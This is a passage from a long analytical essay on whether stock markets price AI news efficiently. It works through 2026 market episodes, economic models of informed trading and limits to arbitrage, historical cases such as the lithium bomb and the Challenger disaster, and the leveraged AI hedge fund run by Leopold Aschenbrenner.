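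The selling then spread, and on 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold companies they thought AI might hurt (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). AppLovin, the advertising software company, lost almost a fifth of its value. In the study by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, AppLovin was the S&P 500 company whose shares had risen most reliably when AI use grew. Investors seem to have been very unsure whether AI would help or hurt the company.

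### A sell-off after a work of fiction

On Sunday 22 February, a little-known firm called Citrini Research published an essay titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Written as if from June 2028, it describes a financial crisis set off by a drop in spending after AI agents replaced many office workers. The essay contained hardly any new facts. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by more than 1% and the Dow Jones index by 1.7%, according to Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026). The software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and IBM lost 13%, as Small (2026) reports in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*.

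A 1% fall in the index is not unusual, and the essay was not the only news. The US government was replacing some of its tariffs with others, and Anthropic announced that its programming tool, Claude Code, could help modernize software written in COBOL, an old programming language. Many banks and insurers still run COBOL software on IBM computers, and the announcement probably caused most of IBM's loss. The timing also suggests that the essay was not the only cause of the market's fall. It had been available since Sunday, yet the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose, which surprised Steve Sosnick of the brokerage Interactive Brokers (Sosnick, 2026, *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*).

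One event study helps to separate the two explanations, though it didn't set out to. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) divided 24 companies into eight that sell services for old computer systems, such as IBM and Accenture, and sixteen financial companies that use such systems, such as JPMorgan. Gong measured their returns relative to seven large software companies, around Tuesday 24 February:

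| | Monday to Wednesday | Tuesday and Wednesday | Monday alone (the difference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service companies | −6.4% | −0.9% | −5.5% |
| Financial companies | −2.6% | +0.3% | −2.9% |

Nearly all of the fall therefore came on Monday. IBM accounts for at most 1.6 points of the service companies' 5.5-point fall, so investors also marked down its competitors, as the COBOL news would imply. Banks and insurers fell by more than the software companies did, even though the COBOL news should have helped them by making their old systems cheaper to replace. Their fall fits the essay better than the COBOL news, since the essay predicted financial trouble, although the tariff news could also have contributed.

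Gong's standard errors, 1.4 points for the service companies and 0.6 for the financial ones, are too small because similar companies tend to fall together, a problem that also weakened the ChatGPT study. The evidence that these falls weren't chance is therefore not as strong as those errors make it look. Gong also found that service companies fell 2.2% relative to software around an Anthropic event on 27 January. Around an Anthropic report on jobs in March, the service companies didn't move and the financial companies fell 3.1%. With only three events and a different pattern each time, it is hard to say what investors were reacting to.

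Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the week's dip possibly the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In an efficient market, an essay like Citrini's, which only draws out the consequences of known facts, shouldn't move prices. Working out those consequences may be hard, and Citrini may have done some of the work for investors. That would mean prices had not previously reflected public information about AI very well. Or traders may have sold because they expected other readers to sell, in which case the fall was noise. Either way, the episode is evidence against the view that AI stock prices are efficient from day to day.

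### Did software stocks recover?

The S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 33% from its record on 28 October 2025 to its low on 10 April 2026 (Carew and McGee, 2026, *Momentum, leveraged trading keep software stocks on roller coaster*). It then rose 33% from that low, which left it 11% below the record, before falling and rising again. By 6 October 2026 it was up 5% for the year, and CrowdStrike had more than doubled since January (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*).

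Higher earnings forecasts explain only part of this recovery. Between the end of March and October, analysts raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, which makes expected earnings about 6% higher. The index rose roughly 40% from its April low. The remaining increase of about a third must have come from investors paying more for each dollar of expected earnings, mostly because they changed their views about later years or the return they required.

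The sell-off was also about later years. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026) found that forecasts of near-term software earnings were rising in February, and concluded that the data did not yet support the fears about AI. But an investor who fears that AI will replace software companies in 2030 can accept every forecast for 2026 and still sell. Strong earnings in 2026 are some evidence against that fear, because companies about to lose their customers usually show signs of it. But one strategist told Jose that the real test might come in the second half of 2027, when more data centers will be running.

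The size of the swings is harder to defend than their direction. A 33% fall and a 40% rise within a year could both have been correct only if the outlook for the 2030s got much worse and then much better. Nothing that happened in between obviously changed the outlook that much.

Some of the trading had little to do with AI. Carew and McGee point to momentum traders, who buy whatever has been rising and sell whatever has been falling, and to leveraged funds, which use borrowed money or derivatives to double a stock's daily return. For example, a fund with $100 from investors would have $200 of exposure to a stock. If the stock falls 10%, the fund loses $20, leaving it with $80 of investors' money and $180 of exposure. To get back to double, it has to sell $20 of exposure after the price has fallen. After a 10% rise, it has to buy $20 of exposure. The number of US funds that multiply or reverse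 the moves of a single stock grew from 28 at the end of 2023 to 486 by August 2026, and about 60 of them track software companies. Nobody has measured how much of the software swing these funds caused.

MSCI also argued that investors had sold the whole industry without distinguishing between companies. Its evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the usual form of the calculation it used compares the average US software stock with the average foreign one, and two averages can match while the companies within them diverge widely. There are signs that investors did distinguish. *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026), from the BIS, an international organization of central banks, reports on listed funds that lend to private companies. Between October and early March, the funds that had lent most to software companies did about 5 percentage points worse than the others.

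The S&P 500 index's recovery also doesn't cover Thomson Reuters or RELX, since neither is in the index, so investors may have been right about legal databases even if they were wrong about software in general.

### Stocks fell on the day of the Riemann proof

On Friday 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a second major result, which improved on OpenAI's September solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3% that day and the S&P 500 fell 3.7%.

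The coincidence led one user of the forum LessWrong to ask whether investors might refuse to fund the computing needed for superhuman AI even when it is within reach (Pretentious Penguin, 2026, *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?*). That could happen, since a falling share price makes it harder for a company to raise money, but the events of 20 November are very weak evidence for it.

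Nvidia's shares had already been falling for weeks when Jensen Huang resigned as head of the company. They had peaked on 6 October, and on 5 November, a week before he resigned, the Nasdaq entered a correction, which usually means a fall of 10% from a recent high (dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Plummet As AI Concerns Resurface*, 2026). On the day of his resignation, Nvidia's stock dropped 14% at the open, then rebounded 11% from its low to end the day down 4.3%. AMD and Broadcom, which compete with Nvidia, rose more than 5% that day (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade*, 2026). Investors were apparently worried about Nvidia but still confident that chip sales would be strong.

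That confidence had faded by 20 November. The Nasdaq lost 10.8% in the six trading days after the close on the 12th. On the 20th, reports emerged that the US securities regulator was examining Nvidia's accounting, and Nvidia fell 14%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). AMD and Broadcom now fell more than 10% as well. Investors also thought the Federal Reserve was nearly certain to raise interest rates in December.

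Against this background, a positive reaction to the proof would have been invisible. If the proof had raised prices by 0.65%, like the news about distant profits in the earlier example, the Nasdaq would have fallen about 5.9% without it instead of 5.3%. It also isn't clear that the proof should have raised share prices. It is strong evidence about what AI can do, but nobody pays for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and investors may have been expecting something like it after AI solved Navier-Stokes in September.

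Anthropic's shares fell 8.5%, compared with 7.1% for the technology companies in the S&P 500 and 12% for CoreWeave. It was only Anthropic's second day on the stock exchange, so there was far too little price history to calculate an abnormal return. With more history, its shares would probably have been a cleaner test, because Claude helped to find the proof.

The timing also does little to show why stocks fell on Friday. The mathematician Kit Yates had published a post about the announcement, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), by 10:05 a.m. in New York, 35 minutes after trading began. Independent mathematicians confirmed on Saturday that computer checks had accepted the proof. The Nasdaq 100 rebounded strongly after the weekend, then lost nearly all of the gain by Wednesday (dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York*, 2026). Anyone who attributes Friday's fall to doubt about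 AI would, by the same logic, have to attribute the rebound to the proof's confirmation.

The 10-year Treasury yield fell by as much as 14 basis points on 20 November as frightened investors moved their money into government bonds. A researcher who included the Riemann proof in a larger study of AI milestones would record a big drop in yields after good AI news, like the one Andrews and Farboodi found around model releases, but the likely cause of this drop was a stock market panic.

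The table rates each episode by how quickly prices responded to public information, how much of the price movement looks like noise, and whether later events have supported that movement.

| Episode | Speed | Noise | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Slow: a week after the release and a month after the cost figure | Moderate: chip stocks fell most, as the news implied, but 17% is a lot for old information | Chip demand boomed, though fear of a slump may have been reasonable |
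| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Fast | Low among Chinese labs, unclear for the wider market | Unknown for Zhipu and MiniMax; the threat to US labs looks smaller than it did |
| Anthropic's plug-ins and the software sell-off, January to April 2026 | Slow: two trading days after the launch, in a slide that had already begun | High: a fall of a third, then a rise of about 40% | Too pessimistic so far for software as a whole; the fears concern later years |
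| Citrini's essay, February 2026 | Slow: the market opened flat a day after publication | High: few new facts, and banks fell on news that should have helped them | Untested until 2028, but CrowdStrike more than doubled in 2026 |
| Riemann proof, November 2026 | Impossible to tell | Impossible to tell | Impossible to tell |

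## How a few informed investors can set a price, and when they cannot

In several of these episodes, investors seem to have struggled to work out what a piece of AI news meant. One explanation is that very few of them understand AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was starting a hedge fund, wrote in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". He thought that perhaps a few hundred people could see what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs.

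### The scarcity argument

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

- Judging what AI will do takes rare knowledge.
- Few of the people who have that knowledge invest much money.
- Other investors can't tell a good analysis of AI from a bad one, so they can't simply buy the knowledge they lack.
- AI prices therefore mostly reflect the guesses of people who don't understand AI, which makes them noisy or biased.

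The claim about rare knowledge is more convincing for AI technology than for the profits from it. Someone at an AI lab may well know better than a fund manager how good next year's models will be. But an investor also has to know which companies will make money from them, and lab researchers have no obvious advantage there.

People had this argument long before Aschenbrenner. *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, a blog post from before ChatGPT, noted that shares in Alphabet, which owns the AI lab DeepMind, rose only about 4% around the time DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, while the Nasdaq rose 2%. The post concluded that investors confidently rejected the idea of superintelligence within ten years, and were probably right because they had money at stake. One reader replied that most people who buy stocks have never heard the arguments about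 superintelligence, and asked why anyone should defer to them.

The same dispute arose in 2023 in the comments on Chow and colleagues' post about low interest rates. A reader objected that investors' doubts about AGI were nothing new, because everyone already knew that most wealthy and influential people didn't expect it soon. A co-author replied that market efficiency doesn't depend on consensus. On this view, the people who know the most have the most to gain from trading, so they trade and set the price even if everyone else is ignorant.

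Another reader objected that even if investors with $1 trillion expected AGI soon, they could buy only a small part of the chip, cloud and AI industries, and a much larger pool of investors would be willing to sell to them at higher prices. The reader compared this to the 2020 US presidential election, when well-informed bettors made money from people who thought Donald Trump could still overturn the result, but the informed bettors didn't have enough money to correct the odds. The post's author answered that a price can change without much trading, as long as nobody wants to trade against the informed investors.

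Informed investors have a reason to trade in either case. Whether they can set the price depends on how other investors respond when informed buying pushes it up. The others might sell, or they might wonder what the buyers know.

### If nobody learns from the price

Suppose 2% of the money in a market belongs to investors who think a share is worth $150, and the other 98% to investors who think it is worth $100. All of them have the same tolerance for risk, so each dollar of capital buys or sells in proportion to the gap between its owner's estimate and the price. Nobody changes their estimate because of what others are doing. The informed investors' purchases have to equal the others' sales:

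0.02 × ($150 − P) = 0.98 × (P − $100),

which gives P = $101.

If the informed investors are right, the share is $49 too cheap. That gives them a strong incentive to buy, but each additional share adds to their risk, so they stop long before the price gets near $150. To bring it to $125, they would need half of all the money in the market. If they are more confident than the others and buy twice as many shares for each dollar of mispricing they see, the price still rises only to about $102.

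The error here is a bias because it is always in the direction of the majority's opinion. If a well-informed minority values AI companies in general more highly than the majority does, all of those companies' shares will be too cheap, and more news won't correct the prices unless it changes the majority's mind.

### If everyone learns from the price

A famous model from 1980 assumes the opposite. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, considered a share that will pay

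u = θ + ε.

An investor can learn θ at a cost c, for example by hiring AI researchers, but nobody can learn ε in advance. A fraction λ of investors pay to learn θ. The rest see only the price, but they know from experience that it tends to be high when θ is high.

Uninformed investors can't work out θ exactly from the price, because the price also depends on x, the number of shares for sale per investor, which varies for unrelated reasons. A pension fund might sell shares to pay pensions, for example, and they can't tell its sales from those of someone who has bad news about the company.

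Each informed investor buys (θ − P)/(aσ²) shares, where a measures how much investors dislike risk and σ² is the variance of ε. (This ignores interest.) An uninformed investor can see the price and knows how much people like herself are buying. Since all purchases have to add up to the supply, she can work out informed demand minus supply, which is

λ(θ − P)/(aσ²) − x.

She knows everything in this expression except θ and x. Rearranging it and allowing for the average supply x̄ gives the best signal she can extract from the price:

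w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄).

The signal equals the informed investors' knowledge plus a random error that averages zero. With fewer informed investors, a sale by the pension fund looks like a bigger change in informed opinion, so the error is larger, though still as likely to be positive as negative. Its size is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the informed share, and its variance to 1/λ², so halving the informed share quadruples the variance.

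In this market, uninformed investors need to know only how reliably a high price indicates good news, not how to judge an analysis of AI.

To see how much this helps, suppose θ averages $100, θ and ε each have a standard deviation of $30, and the error in the signal has a standard deviation of $15 when 10% of investors are informed. The table leaves out the discount investors demand for bearing risk.

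| Informed share | Standard deviation of the error in the signal | Average price when θ is $150 | Average price when θ is $50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $7.50 | $148 | $52 |
| 10% | $15 | $141 | $59 |
| 5% | $30 | $127 | $73 |
| 2.5% | $60 | $112 | $88 |

With 10% of investors informed, the price moves more than four fifths of the way to $150, because uninformed investors see it rising and raise their own estimates. Even with only 2.5% informed, the price reaches $112, compared with $101 or $102 if nobody learned from the price.

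When few investors are informed, the price moves too little in response to both good and bad news. The shortfall is the same size in both cases, so the errors cancel out over many unrelated companies, leaving prices noisy but not biased. An uninformed investor can't profit from these errors because she doesn't know whether the news is good or bad.

I think this is less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because the values of most AI companies depend on the same question of how much AI will do and how soon. If AI does much more than people expected, or does it much sooner, nearly all of these companies will have been underpriced at once, and there won't be a second, independent AI boom to offset the error. A market with few informed investors can therefore be unbiased on average across all the ways AI could have gone and still misprice these companies in the same direction for a decade.

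### Why some knowledge has to stay out of the price

So far λ has been fixed, but investors can choose whether to become informed. If the price revealed everything the informed knew, nobody would pay for information they could get free from the price. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and anyone who did pay could make a lot of money. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to get. The market settles at what they call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where the informed earn just enough extra to cover the cost of their information.

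At that point, the fraction of the variation in θ that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. In the example n is 1. If information costs enough to make e^(2ac) equal to 1.2, the price reveals 80% of the variation, and 10% of investors pay to be informed. If the cost doubles, the price reveals only 56%, and the informed share falls to between 5% and 6%.

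The formula doesn't include the size of the supply shocks, which represent random buying and selling. If the shocks become twice as large, trading on information becomes more profitable, the informed share doubles to 20%, and the price is as informative as before. So many people trading AI stocks for poor reasons don't necessarily make prices less informative, because the chance to profit from their trades attracts informed investors.

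If few investors understand AI, those who do should be earning unusual profits, and others should be copying or hiring them. This is a problem for the argument that informed investors are scarce, because their knowledge can stay scarce only if it is hard to acquire. A fund can't learn about AI in a week, but funds have had four years since ChatGPT's release.

The best defense of the argument is that investors can't tell good analysis from bad. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that anyone who pays c learns the true θ. But a fund manager hiring an AI expert has to choose among people with impressive credentials, some of whom predict an economic revolution and others a crash. If she can't tell whose analysis is good, she may pay c and get bad analysis, or decide not to pay at all.

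### Is there any experience to learn from?

Whether scarce knowledge makes prices noisy or lastingly biased therefore depends mostly on whether other investors learn the right amount from prices. In the model, they know how much to learn because they have watched the same market many times and seen how often a high payoff followed a high price.

This is realistic for quarterly earnings, which companies have reported many thousands of times, but much less so for transformative AI, which hasn't happened before. When a chip stock doubles, an outsider doesn't know how much of the buying came from people who understand AI and how much from people who like the story. If she assumes most of it came from people who like the story, she sells, and the market behaves like the one with the $101 price. If she assumes most of it came from people who understand AI, she buys, and when she is wrong the price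 ends up too high. She may not find out whether she was wrong until the profits arrive or fail to arrive.

Investors can also learn from people directly. Goldman (2025), in a *Fortune* profile of Aschenbrenner, repeats Graham Duncan's story that a major technology fund held on to its shares during the DeepSeek crash in January 2025 after an analyst there said, "Leopold says it's fine". Duncan is an investor in Aschenbrenner's fund and an adviser to it, so the story may be a little flattering. If it is true, Aschenbrenner's opinion influenced far more money than he managed, which the 2% calculation doesn't allow for.

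**Knowledge may also take time to reach everyone.** The economists Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein modeled this in 1999. Suppose a share costs $100, and news that adds $50 to its value breaks into five equal parts, with a different fifth of investors starting with each part. Every month each group learns one more part, and none of these investors draws conclusions from the price. The price then rises by $10 a month for five months. Other traders in the model know nothing about the news and buy because the price has been rising. They speed up the adjustment at first, but they can't tell when the price fully reflects the news, so they push it past $150.

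If understanding of AI spreads this way over several years, Aschenbrenner could have been right that AI stocks were too cheap in 2024, and those stocks could still become too expensive later for much the same reason.

Disagreement among investors can push prices up. To bet against a company, an investor has to *short* its shares, which means borrowing them, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. The economist Edward Miller pointed out in 1977 that if shorting is difficult, pessimists can only avoid the shares, so optimists set the price.

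Suppose estimates of a share's value run evenly from $50 to $150, and the most optimistic fifth of investors have enough money to buy every share. The price will be $130, which is what the least optimistic of those buyers will pay. If the estimates instead run from $0 to $200, the average is still $100, but the price rises to $160. People disagree about AI more than about almost anything else in the economy, so this could make AI stocks too expensive.

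Miller's argument can't explain why AI companies would be too cheap. *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* notes that an investor who expects superintelligence doesn't need to short anything and can "just buy AI companies". The argument does suggest that companies whose business AI will destroy may stay too expensive, because informed investors would have to short them.

### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

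The best-known evidence on how well expert knowledge gets into prices comes from RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb, but a colleague who knew refused to tell him. Alchian looked up the producers of the likely metals in a government yearbook and asked a broker for their share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America's stock had shot up, and he correctly concluded that the metal was lithium. When he circulated a memo about it, RAND told him to withdraw it.

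The memo no longer exists, so Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the exercise with old newspaper prices. The US first tested a lithium-fueled bomb on 1 March 1954. Lithium Corporation's stock rose 28% that month, while the Dow Jones index rose 2% and returns for producers of the other candidate metals ranged from -5% to 20%. Lithium Corporation gained 461% over the whole year. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) used stricter statistical tests and also supported Alchian's conclusion, though the results depended somewhat on the period used to estimate the stock's normal returns.

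Lithium's role in the bomb was less secret than the story suggests. On 28 January 1954, more than a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named Lithium Corporation as one of three producers. But the stock had already begun to rise by then, and it went from $5.13 at the end of December to $8.88 just before the test. Newhard suspects that insiders were trading, which the law hardly restricted at the time. Demand for lithium in grease and ceramics was also growing quickly, which would have helped the stock even without a bomb.

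It is also unclear whether the price was right. Newhard's figures imply that the market valued the whole company at about $21 million at the end of 1954, around 70 times that year's profit. Its annual profit through 1959 never exceeded $763,000. Investors had found the right company, but they may have overestimated how much money it would make, a mistake that AI investors can easily make too.

### Which part failed on the Challenger

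The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. The next day's *New York Times* reported that there were no ideas yet about the cause. A presidential commission took more than four months to blame the seals in the booster rockets made by Morton Thiokol.

Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, looked at what happened to the shares of the four main shuttle contractors that day:

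| | Share of sales from NASA | Lowest point in the first half hour | End of the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morton Thiokol | 18% | Trading halted | −11.9% |
| Lockheed | 9% | −5.1% | −2.1% |
| Martin Marietta | 11% | −8.5% | −3.3% |
| Rockwell | 12% | −6.1% | −2.5% |

So many people wanted to sell Morton Thiokol shares that the stock exchange stopped trading in them at 11:52, five minutes after the news reached the trading floor. The other three stocks fell and then recovered.

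With four companies to choose from, a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time. Morton Thiokol also depended most on NASA, so it should have fallen most whoever was at fault. The size of its fall is better evidence, because Maloney and Mulherin estimate that its larger share of NASA sales would explain a drop of only about 4.5%, and it fell 11.9%. The fall wiped out $200 million of the company's value, and by their rough count of settlements, unpaid repairs and lost contracts, the disaster cost it about that much. Three quarters of that cost is estimated profit on a contract it decided not to bid for. Analysts at several brokerages had called the fall an overreaction.

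Morton Thiokol's engineers had recommended that morning that NASA postpone the launch because they worried about the seals in the cold. But Maloney and Mulherin couldn't find any trader who had used this knowledge. Company insiders reported no sales that day, and investors sold less than $2 million of the stock between the explosion and the halt. The stock didn't trade on the exchange again until the halt ended, when its price was $2 lower.

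This supports the claim in the 2023 dispute that a price can move without much trading. If any investors were informed, they didn't have to outweigh the rest of the market, because a few large sell orders seem to have been enough to make other investors suspicious.

### A cancer cure on the front page

EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, had rights to two drugs that had shrunk tumors in mice. The journal *Nature* published the research in November 1997, and newspapers including the *New York Times* reported it. Investors soon lost interest. On Sunday 3 May 1998, the *Times* ran another story about the drugs on its front page. EntreMed's stock had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday it opened at $85 and closed near $52. It closed above $30 over the next three weeks. Other biotechnology stocks rose too.

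The science was more than five months old, so at least one of the prices was probably wrong. If the research justified $52, too few of the people who understood the *Nature* article bought the stock while it was available at $12 all winter. If it justified $12, experts on cancer drugs failed to stop the public from paying $52.

The story did contain some news. The Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity* reports that it quoted the head of the National Cancer Institute as saying that he had no higher priority than testing the drugs in patients, and the Nobel laureate James Watson as saying that their discoverer would "cure cancer in two years". Investors who couldn't judge the research might reasonably have taken these as expert opinions. But some investors on internet message boards expected the stock to jump just because the story was on the front page, and it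 did. At least some of the buyers were probably betting that others would buy, as some of the sellers after the Citrini essay may have been betting that others would sell.

These cases, like the AI episodes, are famous and probably not typical, but the differences between them are useful. Some people already knew which metal was in the bomb and which part of the shuttle was faulty, but nobody knew whether EntreMed's cancer drugs would work in humans, and finding out would take years of trials. Long-run AI is much more like the cancer drugs, because few people can evaluate the public research and the payoff is years away. Of the three, the market also priced EntreMed worst. The stock's price was at least as plausibly too high as too low, so the comparison doesn't particularly favor people who think AI stocks are too cheap.

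### Is AI expertise still scarce among investors?

In 2023, one participant in the dispute over interest rates could say that financial analysts almost never discussed AGI. By September 2026, the head of Nvidia was announcing on X that AGI had arrived. Almost every professional investor had probably heard the case for rapid AI progress by then, but that doesn't mean they could evaluate it.

Anecdotes conflict on how scarce AI expertise is among investors. The manager of a leading hedge fund, who had invested in Aschenbrenner's fund, told Goldman in 2025 that Aschenbrenner's team was "way more sophisticated on AI investing than anyone else I speak to", which suggests that expertise was still rare. But the team's research director was Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who had worked on AI safety, so a fund can hire this kind of knowledge if it knows whom to ask. Specialist research also reaches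 investors who don't employ specialists, as the outside analyses of DeepSeek did before the crash.

None of this comes close to measuring λ. Counting the AI researchers who work at investment funds wouldn't measure it either, because a researcher contributes to λ only in proportion to the money that follows her advice and the risk its owners will take. The count would also require deciding which experts understand AI, which investors are assumed to be unable to do.

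If language models give every investor cheap analysis, it may no longer matter whether a few informed investors can set a price. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether news headlines about 4,123 US stocks were good or bad for the companies. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, all after the model's training data ended. On about 90% of days, the stocks it rated, taken together, initially moved in the direction its ratings implied.

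Prices also kept drifting in that direction for another day or two. Buying the stocks GPT-4 rated favorably and shorting those it rated unfavorably earned 0.34% a day before trading costs, though only traders with very low costs could have kept much of it. The drift was larger for small companies and after bad news. Prices hardly drifted after earnings reports or clinical trial results, but drifted a lot after news that is harder to interpret, such as share sales by company insiders. Smaller language models mostly couldn't predict the drift. Lopez-Lira and Tang take this as a sign that the ability to reason about complicated news is scarce among investors, which is a short-term version of the scarcity argument.

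They also found that the strategy got worse over time, and suggest this was because investors were starting to use language models themselves. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe interest rate divided by the volatility, was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. I don't find this explanation very convincing. The biggest drop, between late 2021 and 2022, came before almost anyone had used ChatGPT. The early 2024 ratio is estimated from only five months of data and has a standard error of about 1.5, so the decline after 2022 could be chance.

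In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper analysis makes prices more informative. But Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, warns that cheaper analysis can also create false signals, and that markets become fragile when many investors rely on similar models. If a thousand investors each misjudge a stock by about $30, independently of one another, their average is off by about $1. But their average would be off by $30 if they all took their estimate from the same language model and it was wrong by that much. Language models could therefore reduce random errors in the prices of AI-related assets but add a systematic one.

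GPT-4's reading of a headline was also easy to check, because the stock moved within two days, but nobody can yet check its forecast of chip profits in 2045. Investors who can't tell good human forecasts of AI from bad ones will have the same trouble with a language model's forecasts, however little those cost.

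## What stops people who understand AI from correcting prices

To correct a price, an investor who can tell good forecasts of AI from bad ones has to buy enough shares to move it, then hold them until other investors agree with her, which could take years. Economists call the costs and risks that hinder her *limits to arbitrage*.

### Investing other people's money

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that even a nearly perfect arbitrage trade can go wrong, although textbooks describe arbitrage as requiring no capital and carrying no risk. In the paper's example, a contract on German government bonds costs 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will make 5,000 marks when the two prices meet. But if the Frankfurt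 price first rises to 250,000 while the London price stays the same, she must immediately pay the Frankfurt exchange 5,000 marks. If she can't, she has to close the trade at a loss, even though the gap between the prices has doubled.

Few people who can spot a wrong price have enough money to correct it, so they mostly invest for clients. The clients can't judge the trade, so they judge the trader by her results. When the price moves further from its correct value, the clients see only a loss, which could come from bad luck or bad judgment. Given what they know, it is reasonable for them to withdraw some money, even though the trade has become more attractive.

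Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example, scaled here to a share that is really worth $100. Pessimistic investors alone would price it at $70. Informed funds have $20 to invest for every share in existence, which raises the price to $90. Then the pessimists become gloomier and, without the funds, would price the share at $60. If the funds still had $20 per share, they could hold the price at $80. But their holdings have lost value, and for every dollar they lose, clients withdraw another 20 cents. That leaves the funds with $16.36 per share, and the price falls to $76.36.

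A patient buyer stood to earn 11% at $90 and stands to earn 31% at $76.36, yet the funds are selling nearly 4% of their shares at the lower price. The fear of ending up in this position also affects earlier prices. If the funds see more than a 35% chance that the pessimism will deepen, they keep some cash in reserve, and the share never reaches $90.

Something like this happened to US bank stocks in 1990 and 1991. Many funds that specialized in cheap stocks bought heavily as prices fell. Prices kept falling, the funds lost most of their clients' money and had to sell, and many had closed by the time bank stocks recovered.

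A fund could forbid withdrawals, but clients don't want to risk being stuck with a bad manager. Lenders can also demand repayment while clients are locked in. Shleifer and Vishny expected new funds to suffer most, because such funds have no long record to reassure anyone.

In their example, the informed funds have the advantage that the price is certain to return to $100. Investors in AI stocks have no such certainty, because prices are volatile and it may take decades to find out whether they were right. Even a well-documented strategy like buying cheap stocks had only about a 60% chance of beating the S&P 500 in a given year, according to Shleifer and Vishny, though its odds were much better over five years. A manager whose view of AI concerns the 2040s may have nothing to show her clients for a long time.

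### How leverage can ruin a correct bet

Borrowing lets a small number of informed investors buy more shares, but it also means that a temporary fall in prices can wipe them out. Suppose a fund has $100 from its clients and borrows another $300 to buy $400 of AI stocks, which is four times leverage. If the stocks fall 25%, they are worth $300, exactly what the fund owes. If the fund then has to sell them to repay the loan, its clients lose everything. If the stocks later double, the clients still have nothing, even though the fund was right about the stocks, while someone who had invested $100 without borrowing has $150.

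Lenders usually act well before a 25% fall. Say they require the clients' money to make up at least 20% of the holdings. After a 10% fall, the fund has $360 of stock and $60 of its clients' money, so the clients' share is about 17%. The fund faces a *margin call*, a demand for more collateral, and if it has no spare cash it must sell $60 of stock to get back to 20%. If its own selling lowers the price by another 5%, it must sell another $60.

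High leverage is a bad idea even without margin calls. A fund that keeps L dollars in stocks for every dollar of its own will typically grow each year, compared with cash, by about

Lμ − ½L²σ²,

measured as the change in the logarithm of its value. Here μ is the stocks' average yearly return above the safe interest rate, and σ is the standard deviation of their yearly returns. The second term arises because a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to repair, and it grows with the square of leverage. The table assumes that AI stocks beat cash by 30% a year on average, which is extremely good, and that σ is 40%, which corresponds to the 2.5% a day in the event-study example.

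| Stocks held per $1 of capital | Typical yearly gain over cash | Fall that wipes out the fund if it can't sell in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 25% | 100% |
| $2 | 32% | 50% |
| $3 | 20% | 33% |
| $4 | −8% | 25% |

Under the Kelly rule, the leverage that maximizes long-run growth is L = μ/σ², where μ is the expected excess return and σ is the volatility. Here, that is about 1.9. At four times leverage, even an investor who is entirely right about AI stocks will usually lose money.

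### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, named Situational Awareness after his essays, illustrates these limits. He started it in 2024 with no investment experience and roughly $225 million from backers including the founders of the payments company Stripe, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). He expected more powerful AI to require far more chips, memory, data centers and electricity, so the fund bought companies that supply these, such as CoreWeave and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix. It also shorted software companies whose products he expected AI to replace, such as Salesforce and Intuit, The Free Press reports.

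This worked for two years. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the fund had gained 1,000% since it opened, including 270% in the first five months of the year. The *Financial Times* reported a gain of 439% for the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

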